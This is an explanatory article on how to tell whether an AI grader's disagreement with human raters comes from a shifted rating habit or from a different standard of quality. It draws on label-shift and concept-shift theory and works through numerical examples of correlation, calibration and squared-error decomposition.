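# Telling shifted rating habits from different standards of quality in AI graders

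## Two reasons an AI grader's scores differ from people's

An AI grader is an AI model that scores a piece of work or marks it pass or fail. The work may be a student's essay, a chatbot's answer, computer code or the record of a safety test. Research papers usually call the grader an LLM judge. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), LLM judges were originally meant to replace human annotators. The practice spread fast, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes it as the dominant way of evaluating language models.

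AI graders are also widely used in education. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that they scored Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters. But the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that three leading models, marking 761 psychology essays, matched the examiners' degree class only 63% of the time at one university and 35% at another. AI graders are also used to assess safety. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) uses one to score chatbot answers for social bias. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had two OpenAI models score customer-service calls handled by AI, partly on safety measures.

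A general-purpose model needs no special training to grade. Whoever runs it writes instructions in ordinary language, called a prompt, and attaches the item to be graded. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) gave their models the essay question, the rubric, the permitted range of scores and the essay, and asked for a number with a short explanation. A rubric is a written statement of what earns which score, and it can contain very little detail. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) compared prompts that gave little more than the scale and the names of any traits to score with prompts that spelled out what each score requires. With Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric moved the average on one set of school essays from 0.39 points below the human average to 0.05 below,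 on a six-point scale. On essays by learners of English, it widened the gap from 0.66 to 0.83 points on a five-point scale.

The grading scale also affects how closely AI graders match people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest match on a 0–5 scale and the loosest on 0–10. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026) tested 27 prompts on each of three models and found that the effect of changing the prompt depends on the model, so a prompt that works well with one may not work well with another. Findings about an AI grader therefore apply to a particular combination of model, prompt, rubric and scale.

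### A shifted scale, a different standard, and noise

When an AI grader gives an answer 2 and a person gives it 3, the difference may come from a shifted rating prior. A rating prior is how likely a grader is to give each score before seeing the item. Some teachers, for example, almost never give the top mark. Language models have such habits too. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) reports that models favoured some numbers over others when prompted for a random number within a scoring range, with no text to grade.

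The missing point may also come from a different judgment standard. A judgment standard is what a grader counts as better or worse, and it shows in how the grader ranks items, after allowing for noise. Mathew and colleagues found that their models scored short or underdeveloped essays higher than human raters did, and scored longer essays with small grammar or spelling errors lower. This kind of difference can reverse the order of two essays, which a habit of marking low would not do.

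Graders can differ in how they use the scale. Severity is a grader's general tendency to score low, and leniency is the opposite. A grader's offset is its mean score minus the human mean score on the same items, so a severe grader has a negative offset. Graders vary widely in severity, as with the ChatGPT versions in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) and the twelve graders in Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), whose severities spanned 219 points of a 1,000-point scale.

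A threshold is the level of perceived quality at which a grader moves from one score to the next, such as from a 2 to a 3. A severe grader has higher thresholds. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a statistical model in which people and the AI grader each apply their own thresholds to a hidden quality score. Differences between these thresholds are differences of scale. Features such as length can also raise or lower the AI grader's version of the hidden score, which is a difference of standard.

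Scale compression means that a grader uses a narrower range of scores than people do, scoring weak work too high and strong work too low. In the Cambridge study, every AI system scored essays that examiners marked 75 out of 100 several points lower on average, and essays marked 50 several points higher. A compressed grader can still have an offset of zero if the errors at the two ends cancel. Sometimes people use the narrower range, as in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, where human ratings of bias followed the same trend as the AI grader's.

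Random noise in either rater's scores can look like a shifted scale or a different standard. Noise is the part of a score that would change if the same rater scored the same work again. AI graders' scores are noisy because a language model picks its words partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which graders repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. People's scores are noisy too. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) studied program code that software had reconstructed from finished programs. On single items, its one human rater's scores differed from the AI grader's by about as much as they differed from the human's own repeat scores.

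Noise can look like a different standard because it scrambles the order of the items. It can also look like scale compression. Some of the essays at the top of a human ranking got there partly by luck, and a second reading would on average lower their scores. A grader with no compression will therefore look too harsh on the top essays and, for the same reason, too lenient on the bottom ones. Sunkavalli's graders averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian exam essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. Because of this effect, Sunkavalli treats both figures as upper bounds. Part of the Cambridge pattern may have the same cause, although the universities had already moderated those marks.

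Human disagreement is partly noise, but for many items it can also arise because the criteria allow more than one reasonable reading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* calls this "rating indeterminacy." The single human score in the data is then one of several acceptable answers, and a grader that gives a different score has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Ten answers and two graders

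Readers can easily mistake one kind of disagreement for another. For example, suppose people and two AI graders score the same ten answers from 1 to 5.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Grader A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Grader B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

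The most common check is exact agreement, the share of items on which the grader gives the same score as the human. A matches on one item (10%) and B on four (40%). B's mean score is 3.2, the same as the human's, while A's is 2.3, an offset of −0.9. B also gives each score exactly as often as the human does. On these figures alone, B looks like the better grader.

Grader B would be a bad choice. Grader A scores each answer one point below the human score, with a minimum of 1, so it keeps the human order almost intact. B gives a 4 to the worst answer and a 2 to one of the good ones. Of the 39 pairs in which the two answers got different human scores, A reverses none and ties two, while B reverses twelve and ties five.

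Correlation detects this. For each answer, we multiply the human score's difference from the human average by the grader's score's difference from the grader's own average, then add up the ten products. We divide the total by the square root of (the sum of squared human differences × the sum of squared grader differences). The result lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line. For A this gives 13.4/√(15.6 × 12.1), or about 0.98. For B it gives 5.6/15.6, or about 0.36. Because each difference is taken from the rater's own average, adding a constant to all of a grader's scores doesn't change the correlation. Multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change it either.

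Rank correlation also ignores the sizes of the gaps. The usual version, Spearman's, is the same calculation done on ranks, as Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) explain in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*. Tied items share their average rank. Spearman's correlation is 0.99 for A and 0.38 for B.

A is also easy to repair. Adding one point to each of its scores makes them match people's on nine of the ten answers. The tenth stays wrong because A gave a 1 both to the answer people scored 1 and to the two they scored 2, so no later arithmetic can separate them. For B, even the best relabelling, chosen using the human scores, matches on only six answers, and it has to place some of B's lower scores above higher ones.

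The table doesn't show whether B applies its own standard or scores partly at random. Running B again on the same ten answers would help. If the scores change a lot, much of the problem is noise. If they stay the same, noise in B is not the explanation, but its judgment could still be unsound. Norman and colleagues found two models that repeated their verdicts very reliably while clearly favouring an answer for its position on the page.

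So exact agreement and matching averages can both mislead. A harmless shift in scores lowers exact agreement, and lucky matches raise it. Shuffling the ten human scores at random would leave about two in the right place, which is more than A matched. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that discounts the matches expected by chance. On a standard set of chatbot comparisons, the best of Norman and colleagues' 21 graders by this measure had a kappa of only 0.51, despite 85% exact agreement.

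Graders with nearly the same average can still disagree on individual essays. When Kucia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B score the content of student essays with the full rubric, its mean was 0.02 points from the human mean, yet it gave the human score on just 12% of the essays. The scale's half-point steps made exact matches hard to get, but the typical miss was 0.72 points. A large gap between averages doesn't explain the disagreement either. In Singh and colleagues' study, human scores on one safety measure for telephone-company calls were four to six times those of the AI graders. The averages don't show whether the models overlooked a kind of event that people count or needed stronger signs before counting it.

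Two graders can have a high rank correlation and still disagree about the size of a difference. The AI grader in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* ranked the methods under test much as the human rater did, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but the gap it reported between raw and improved code was 2.8 times as large as the human rater's. The evidence is thin, with only one rater and 20 pairs, and it doesn't settle which of the two had the size of the gap right.

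The two kinds of measure are most useful together. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, compared three AI graders and found that they agreed hardly more on rankings than on absolute scores. If the graders had differed only in severity, their rankings would have agreed much better.

The distinction matters because arithmetic, based on a modest number of human scores, can often correct a difference of scale but can't correct a difference of standard. If the grader ranks items differently from people, applying the same adjustment to every score won't produce the human ranking.

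*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can correct how widely models spread their scores while leaving the order of those scores much the same. Before extra training on human-labelled examples, three models that scored health advice in Indian languages used about a third of the human spread of scores. Afterwards they used slightly more than the full human spread, but their correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Noise in the human scores may account for part of that low correlation.

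### Strict on one criterion only

Some differences are hard to assign to either reason. On the essays by learners of English, with the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar 1.04 points below people and cohesion only 0.12 below. Specialists in testing call this differential rater functioning, meaning severity that changes with the group, the topic or the criterion. It resembles severity because one could correct for it by adding a point to every grammar score, but it also resembles a different standard, in which grammar matters more than people think it does.

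The average gap between an AI grader's scores and people's doesn't show which reason explains the difference. Suppose people give an essay with strong ideas and many errors 5 for ideas and 3 for grammar, and give a cleaner but duller essay 3 and 4. The first essay wins by 8 to 7. If an AI grader takes one point off both grammar scores, the first essay still wins, by 7 to 6. If another grader takes two points off the first essay's grammar score and none off the second's, it is just as strict on grammar on average, but the duller essay now wins by 7 to 6.

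Kucia and colleagues lean towards the first reading, and recommend estimating such offsets from a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for them. They also offer an explanation that would fit the second reading. They did not tell the model in their prompts that the writers were learners, so it may have applied the standard of a native speaker. If so, the penalty may well grow with the number of errors, and adding a point to every grammar score would leave the essays in the wrong order. Telling which reading is right requires comparing each essay's score with the number of errors it contains.

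## What label-shift and concept-shift theory says can be told apart

Adding a point to every grammar score works only if the grader's gap from people is the same on every essay. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when to expect a constant gap. For a grader that reads an item x and considers which score s it deserves, the rule is:

p(s | x) ∝ p(x | s) × π(s)

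The left side is the grader's belief that x deserves s. On the right, π(s) is the rating prior, and p(x | s) is how common the grader expects items like x to be among those that deserve s. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products are then rescaled to add up to 1. A shifted rating prior changes π(s), while a different judgment standard changes p(x | s). The formula describes the scores of any grader that weighs evidence consistently, though a language model may not do this calculation internally.

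### A constant gap in log-odds

With only two scores, "good" and "bad", the rule is simpler in odds. The odds of "good" are its probability divided by the probability of "bad". The grader's odds after reading the item equal its prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is p(x | good) divided by p(x | bad). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after reading = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

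*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses the same sum to pool the verdicts of several AI graders. The sum includes the prior once, and each verdict adds a term that depends on that grader's accuracy. If people and an AI grader have the same likelihood ratios, their log-odds differ only by the difference between their log prior odds, which is the same for every item.

Suppose people expect good and bad answers to be equally common, which makes their prior odds 1. The AI grader expects one good answer for every four bad ones, so its prior odds are 0.25. Both read three answers.

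| Answer | Likelihood ratio | People's probability of "good" | Grader's probability of "good" | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| Second | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.39 |

The gap is ln 4, or 1.39, in all three cases. The probabilities differ by 0.30, 0.30 and 0.14, so comparing raw probabilities would not show that the gap is constant.

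Now suppose that the third answer is wrong but fluent, and that the AI grader treats fluency as a sign of quality. Its likelihood ratio for that answer is 2, while people's is 0.25. The grader's probability of "good" rises to 0.33, which puts the third answer above the second. People's log-odds are still 1.39 above the grader's on the first two answers but 0.69 below on the third, so adding a single constant to the grader's log-odds can't correct all three.

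The gap can also vary between answers while their order stays the same. Suppose the grader sees the same evidence as people, but each of its log likelihood ratios is half the size of theirs. Its probabilities are then 0.33, 0.20 and 0.11, and the gaps are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69. This is scale compression, in which the gap grows steadily with people's log-odds. If the grader instead favored fluent answers, the gaps would depend on how fluent each answer is.

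A five-point scale has four constants, one for each pair of neighbouring scores, and a shifted prior can occasionally change the order of answers too. Suppose people are certain that one answer deserves a 3, and think another has a 40% chance of deserving a 1 and a 60% chance of deserving a 5. The second answer has the higher average, 3.4. A grader that reads the evidence identically, but whose prior odds of 5 against 1 are a quarter of people's, would average 2.1 on the second answer and so rank it below the first. Order is therefore a slightly imperfect guide to the judgment standard when the evidence on some items is split between distant scores.

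Most graders report only a verdict, without probabilities, which makes a different prior harder to tell from a different standard. Suppose people expect 50% of answers to be good, the AI grader expects 20%, and both pass any answer they rate as more likely good than bad. People then pass answers with a likelihood ratio above 1, and the grader passes those above 4. A second grader that shares people's prior but requires 80% confidence would pass exactly the same answers as the first. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) describes this problem in models of human action, where one simple experiment can't reveal both what people expected and what they were trying to avoid. Its simulations separated the two by varying the strength of the evidence, for example by lowering the contrast of a visual target, because a prior has more influence when the evidence is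 weak.

### Two populations or two raters

This theory was developed for a different problem in machine learning, called distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes three kinds. In label shift, the mix of labels changes, but the items with a given label look the same. In covariate shift, the mix of items changes, but the rule for labelling them doesn't. In concept shift, the mix of items stays the same, but the rule changes.

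*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model flags about 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. If an outbreak is the cause, pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray.

When people and an AI grader score the same pile of work, the mix of items is identical, so any difference in p(score | item) is concept shift in the usual vocabulary, even if the grader is merely harsher. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) applies this idea to human raters. It treats each of 1,481 annotators, who rated the sentiment of 59,235 sentences on a five-point scale, as a separate domain, and takes their disagreement of about 40% as a sign of a large shift in the labelling rule. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses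 the more specific term "annotation shift" for cases where the same image would tend to get a different label, perhaps because the annotators have different instructions or experience.

Calling a grader's severity a shifted prior therefore adds the assumption that the grader and people share p(x | s). Under that assumption, the grader in the table behaves as if it had learned to mark on a set of answers of which a fifth were good. That prior may differ from the share of good answers in the set it is marking now. It also can't be read from the grader's average score, which is 0.25 over the three answers, while its prior probability of "good" is 0.20.

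The closest test of the assumption in language models is *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023). It had models classify film reviews as positive or negative after seeing four labelled examples. With GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, a random positive review ranked above a random negative one more than 95% of the time on average, and this varied little with the choice and order of the examples. The model's verdicts were much worse and varied far more. The researchers estimated the model's prior by having it write 100 reviews and then classify them. The prior leaned positive unless all four examples were negative. Dividing it out improved results across 12 tasks and 12 models, by up to 27 points on a 100-point accuracy measure.

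That is good evidence that a model can order items well while its prior is badly off. It doesn't show that p(x | s) is the same, because a model that gave the evidence too little or too much weight would produce the same order. The models were also small and are now old, and whether a film review is positive is much less open to dispute than whether an essay is good.

### Estimating a changed mix of labels

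If label shift holds, one can work out the new mix of labels without labelling any new items. Lipton and colleagues' method for doing this, Black Box Shift Estimation, needs a fixed model (which can be an AI grader), a labelled batch that the model wasn't trained on, and a new unlabelled batch.

The first step is to run the grader on the labelled batch and build a confusion matrix, a table of how often each verdict occurs with each true label. Suppose half the essays are good, and the grader calls 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones "good". As shares of the whole batch, the entries are 0.40 for good essays called good, 0.10 for good essays called bad, 0.10 for bad essays called good, and 0.40 for bad essays called bad.

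The second step is to run the grader on the new batch and record its verdicts. Say it calls 62% of the essays good. Let w₁ be the factor by which the share of good essays has changed, and w₂ the factor for bad ones. Then:

0.40 w₁ + 0.10 w₂ = 0.62

0.10 w₁ + 0.40 w₂ = 0.38

Solving the equations by inverting the matrix gives w₁ = 1.4 and w₂ = 0.6, so the new batch is 70% good and 30% bad.

The grader can be biased or inaccurate, as long as its errors are stable. Lipton and colleagues make three assumptions. Items with a given label must look the same in both batches, so that the grader makes the same errors on them at the same rates. Every label in the new batch must also occur in the labelled one. Finally, the matrix must have an inverse, and it has none if the grader can't distinguish two of the labels at all. If the grader barely distinguishes them, the equations have a solution, but small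 counting errors change it a lot. Merging the two labels can help.

By the same reasoning, the three assumptions imply that the mix of labels has changed if and only if the mix of verdicts has, so a standard two-sample test on the verdicts is enough to detect a shift. On images of handwritten digits, with half of the 5s removed from one set, this test detected the change more reliably than a leading method that compared the images directly. Without the first assumption, a change in the verdicts still means that the items have changed, but the cause could be something other than the mix of labels. A partial check is to reweight the labelled items by the estimated factors and see whether they now resemble the new ones.

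Corrections to AI-graded pass rates depend on the same first assumption. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that differences in response length, style or prompt type can violate it.

An older method uses probabilities instead of verdicts. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) applies expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two estimates until they settle. The method starts with the model's old prior as its estimate of the new one. Each round multiplies the model's probabilities for each item by the ratio of the current estimate to the old prior, rescales them to add up to 1, and averages them over all items to get the next estimate.

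For the three answers in the table, the AI grader's prior rises from 0.20 to 0.25, then to 0.30, and eventually settles at 0.50. The grader's three probabilities are then 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, the same as people's, although the method used no human scores. Three answers would be far too few in practice, and the result also depends on people's prior being right for this pile. If the fluent wrong answer replaces the third, the same method raises the prior to 1 and classifies all three answers as good.

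In a simulation, Saerens and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of two classes, then applied it to new data in which one class made up 10%. On average over ten runs, expectation-maximisation estimated that share at 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method at 18.1%. Correcting the prior by expectation-maximisation raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true prior. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, also report that expectation-maximisation does better in practice than the confusion-matrix method. But it needs calibrated probabilities, so among items the model rates 70% likely to be good, 70% must be good in the population it was trained on. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), partial calibration isn't enough.

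Language models may not meet these conditions. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* tried both methods for estimating the true mix of labels and found the estimates so unstable that using them made the models' classifications worse.

Neither method compares two raters. If someone ran Black Box Shift Estimation with human labels on a set of essays and then used the same essays as the "new" batch, it would detect no shift, however much the AI grader disagreed with people, because the grader's verdicts would be the same both times. The methods help when one grader moves to new work, but they depend on knowing what kind of shift has occurred.

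Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the unlabelled data can't supply this knowledge. In their example, items of two classes cluster around two centres. Suppose the labelled batch was half good and half bad, and 80% of the new batch comes from the cluster around the good centre. An item exactly midway between the centres has an 80% chance of being good if the mix of labels changed (label shift), but a 50% chance if only the mix of items changed (covariate shift). The new items look identical in both cases, yet every classifier's error rate differs between them, so any method that is right under label shift here is wrong under covariate shift. Similarly, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that a change in the look of medical images can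 alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in how common the disease is.

### Why score distributions can't settle it

A match between how often people and the AI grader give each score doesn't show that the grader is fine, because one can nearly always make the two distributions match. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tests a method called quantile matching, which replaces each of the grader's scores with the human score that has the same share of scores at or below it. If 40% of the grader's scores are 2 or lower and 40% of people's are 3 or lower, a 2 becomes a 3. The mapping depends only on the two distributions, not on which item got which score.

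If the grader's scores were reassigned to the items at random, both distributions would stay the same. Quantile matching would then produce the same map and an equally close match, but the scores would be unrelated to the work. On a five-point scale, ties may make the match rough, but that doesn't affect whether the grader ranks the items correctly. Grader B in the ten-answer example already gave each score exactly as often as people did, so quantile matching would have left its scores unchanged.

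On five sets of human ratings, quantile matching cut the typical error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and raised exact agreement to 55%. Across all the methods that Subasic and colleagues compared, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. This is inevitable for quantile matching, which can't reverse the order of two items because its corrected scores never fall as the original scores rise.

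The same limit applies to monitoring a grader over time. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a kind of concept shift in which the mix of inputs and the mix of labels stay the same and only the link between them changes. Detecting this kind of shift requires labelled data.

### Data and assumptions that restore an answer

One way to tell the causes of a change apart is to assume part of the answer. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) spells out what each assumption implies. If items with a given label look the same as before, any change in the data must come from the mix of labels, and if the mix of items is fixed, it must come from the labelling rule. When two raters score the same pile, the mix of items is fixed, so any difference in their scores beyond chance must come from their rules.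 This does not show whether the rules differ by a constant.

Paired scores, in which people and the grader rate the same items, can settle this. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that, in general, estimating how one variable depends on another requires observing them together. People seldom report probabilities, but the constant-gap test needs them only from the grader. One fits a model in which the log-odds that a person rates an item "good" equal the grader's log-odds plus a constant. For the grader in the table, the constant should be near 1.39. One then adds features of the items, such as length or fluency, to the model. If they help predict the human verdicts, the gap is not constant.

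*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) uses a similar design for tabular data. The method holds an existing model's log-odds fixed and searches for the smallest set of features that corrects them in the new setting. On medical records, it picked out respiratory failure, which became less closely associated with COVID-19 hospitalisation after Omicron arrived. Its weakness for graders is that it can only find features that somebody thought to measure.

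Repeat ratings are needed to remove noise. For two-way choices coded as +1 and −1, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the rate at which different annotators disagree on an item, minus the rate at which one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals half the variance between annotators' own average answers. If different people disagree 40% of the time and one person disagrees with themselves 15% of the time, 25 percentage points of the disagreement are persistent. The identity doesn't show whether severity or a different standard causes the persistent part.

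### Splitting a change between the work and the marking

An AI grader may agree with people less on a new batch of work because the work is harder to grade or because people now mark it differently. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) introduced DISDE, a method that divides a fall in performance between such causes. In their example, a model trained on census records from West Virginia to predict employment was right for 70% of people there and 61% of people in Maryland.

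DISDE compares the two batches on the kinds of item that are common in both. To find these, it trains a classifier to guess which batch an item came from, and gives more weight to items that the classifier can't place. Suppose an AI grader disagrees with people on 20% of last year's essays and 32% of this year's. On the shared kinds of essay, the rate is 24% with last year's human marks and 31% with this year's. The 12-point rise then splits into three parts:

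- 4 points (20 to 24) because kinds of essay that were already hard have become more common;
- 7 points (24 to 31) because the human marks for similar essays have changed;
- 1 point (31 to 32) because of kinds of essay that were rare or absent last year.

Cai and colleagues note that matching the batches on their labels instead of their items turns the method into a check for label shift. Because an average can hide a problem in one group, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether either kind of change has badly affected any sizeable subgroup. When people and a grader score the same pile, however, the first and third parts of the DISDE breakdown are zero by construction, so the whole difference is assigned to the marking, as was already known.

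A newer method needs no performance measure. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, pools two sets of labelled items and trains two classifiers to guess which set each item came from. One sees only the item, and the other sees the item and its label. If the label makes the guess more accurate, the two sets follow different labelling rules. The measure is the drop in prediction error, in units of information:

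D = error(set | item) − error(set | item and label)

D is zero when only the mix of items differs. When the mix is the same and each rule is deterministic, D equals 0.69 (ln 2) times the share of items that the two rules label differently. If the two sets have almost no kinds of item in common, D is close to zero even when the rules differ, so a low value is then little evidence that the rules agree.

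Oda tested this on a simulated change of annotation guidelines. In a dataset of forest types, he swapped two easily confused labels in a region containing 22% of the items. He did not change the items, so checks on the inputs found nothing, but D detected the change at nine standard deviations. D also detected random corruption of 10% of the labels in a set of photographs labelled by people, at 3.3 standard deviations. It did not detect real differences between fast and slow annotators, or between more and less accurate ones. Those differences were too small for the method, so it could also miss a subtle difference between people and an AI grader.

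In another test, Oda gave each record in two datasets a label generated for a different, randomly chosen record. This broke the link between inputs and labels without changing the distribution of either. Checks on the separate distributions found nothing wrong, but D rose from at most 0.0002 to between 0.041 and 0.074.

This method is difficult to use on AI graders for two reasons. First, the two sets must contain different items, because a classifier can memorise one copy of an item and use it to classify the other. We would have to split a pile at random and compare human scores on one half with the grader's scores on the other, which loses the advantages of pairing. Second, the method responds to differences in severity alone. If the three answers in the table were equally common, D would be about 0.04 for a grader that reads the evidence exactly as people do and differs only in its prior.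 That is about as high as the lowest value for the scrambled records, so we can't tell from the size of D whether a constant would correct the grader's scores.

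## Collecting paired ratings and splitting the disagreement

Researchers need paired scores to check whether the gap between human and AI scores is the same on every item. A study that collects them has to meet five requirements.

People and the AI grader must score the same items, because otherwise a gap between their averages may mean only that one side scored better work. *BenGER* (2026), a test of how well AI systems solve German law problems, reports average scores from an AI grader and from people for eleven systems. The AI grader's averages range from 37.8 to 69.3 out of 100, and the human averages from 19.9 to 77.6. The AI grader's narrower range looks like scale compression, but part of the difference may be chance. The AI grader scored 15 solutions per system, while each human average comes from only four or eight gradings, and averages of fewer scores vary more by chance.

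The human raters and the AI grader also need to use the same rubric text and the same scale. If people use a full rubric and the grader uses a short prompt, the effect of the rubric will look like a difference in severity. In Kucia and colleagues' study, that effect was a third of a point on one set of essays.

At least two people must score each item independently, without seeing one another's scores or the grader's. With a single rater, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from noise in the human scores. For SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, three experts rated the summaries twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance, rose from 0.41 to 0.71, as Narayanan (2026) recounts in *Agreement With Humans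 Is Not a Property of the Judge*. Some experts may have corrected real mistakes, but the 0.71 doesn't measure agreement between independent readers. Seeing the grader's verdicts has a similar effect. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work, notes that seeing its AI grader's rulings could only have moved reviewers towards them.

The items must cover the whole range of quality. Suppose a grader's scores equal the human scores plus random error with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.5. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with the grader's scores is 0.89. If the essays are similar and the human scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.71, although the grader's errors are no larger. A set of middling essays would also hide scale compression, which shows in the scores of the best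 and worst essays.

Widening the range of scores may make the correlation higher than it would be on everyday work. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 chatbot answers drawn from the low, middle and high thirds of the AI graders' scores. For one trait, guardedness, human and AI ratings correlated at 0.78 when both covered those 300 answers, and at 0.63 when the AI ratings covered all 2,500. The higher correlation may be due both to comparing ratings of the same answers and to the wider range of scores.

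Finally, the researchers must set part of the data aside for testing, because a correction will nearly always look good on the items used to choose it. In the ten-answer example, the best relabelling of grader B relied on the same human scores it was meant to match. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, likewise advise choosing a pass threshold on one set of labelled items and evaluating the grader on another. The number of items needed depends on the kind of correction.

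### Splitting the squared error

With paired scores, one can divide the total disagreement into parts. Take the grader's score minus the human score on each item, square it, and average the squares. This mean squared difference equals the square of the average difference plus the variance of the differences. The average difference is the offset. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores and r is their correlation, the variance of the differences is s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂, which rearranges to (s₁ − s₂)² + 2·s₁·s₂·(1 − r). So:

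mean squared difference = offset² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2·s₁·s₂·(1 − r)

*Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components* uses the same split to compare a model's predictions with measurements. For the two graders in the ten-answer example, it gives:

| | Squared offset | Squared difference in spread | Correlation term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
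| Grader B | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Offset accounts for nine-tenths of A's error, so adding 0.9 to each of its scores would cut the error from 0.90 to 0.09. All of B's error is in the correlation term, so changing the average or spread of its scores would not bring the error to zero.

The correlation term shrinks with the grader's spread, so a small one doesn't prove that the grader shares people's standard. A grader that gave every answer a 3 would have a squared offset of 0.04, a spread difference of 1.56 and a correlation term of 0. Its total of 1.60 is lower than B's, though it doesn't distinguish between answers. One should therefore report r as well. Noise and unevenly placed thresholds also raise the correlation term, so a large one doesn't prove that the standards differ.

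Many studies report only one part of the split. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected correlations between AI graders and medical experts from 13 studies. They ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. A grader with any of those correlations could still score everything a point too low. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the AI grader's rank correlation with the average of 16 experts was 0.70 on one criterion, but its mean score was 3.50 and the experts' was 4.59. The squared offset alone is 1.19, which is more than A's whole error.

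### Quantity and allocation

Squared differences make no sense for labels such as "pass" and "fail". For labels, Pontius and Millones (2011), who worked on maps made from satellite images, proposed splitting disagreement into two parts. Quantity disagreement arises because two raters use the labels with different frequency. Allocation disagreement is the rest, where the raters give a label equally often but to different items.

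With two labels, one needs to count the items that only the grader passes and the items that only people pass. The quantity disagreement is the difference between these counts divided by the total number of items. The allocation disagreement is twice the smaller count divided by the same total.

Suppose a score of 4 or more is a pass. People pass answers 7, 8, 9 and 10. Grader A passes only 9 and 10, and grader B passes 1, 7, 9 and 10. Both graders disagree with people on two of the ten answers, or 20%. All of A's disagreement is quantity disagreement, and all of B's is allocation disagreement.

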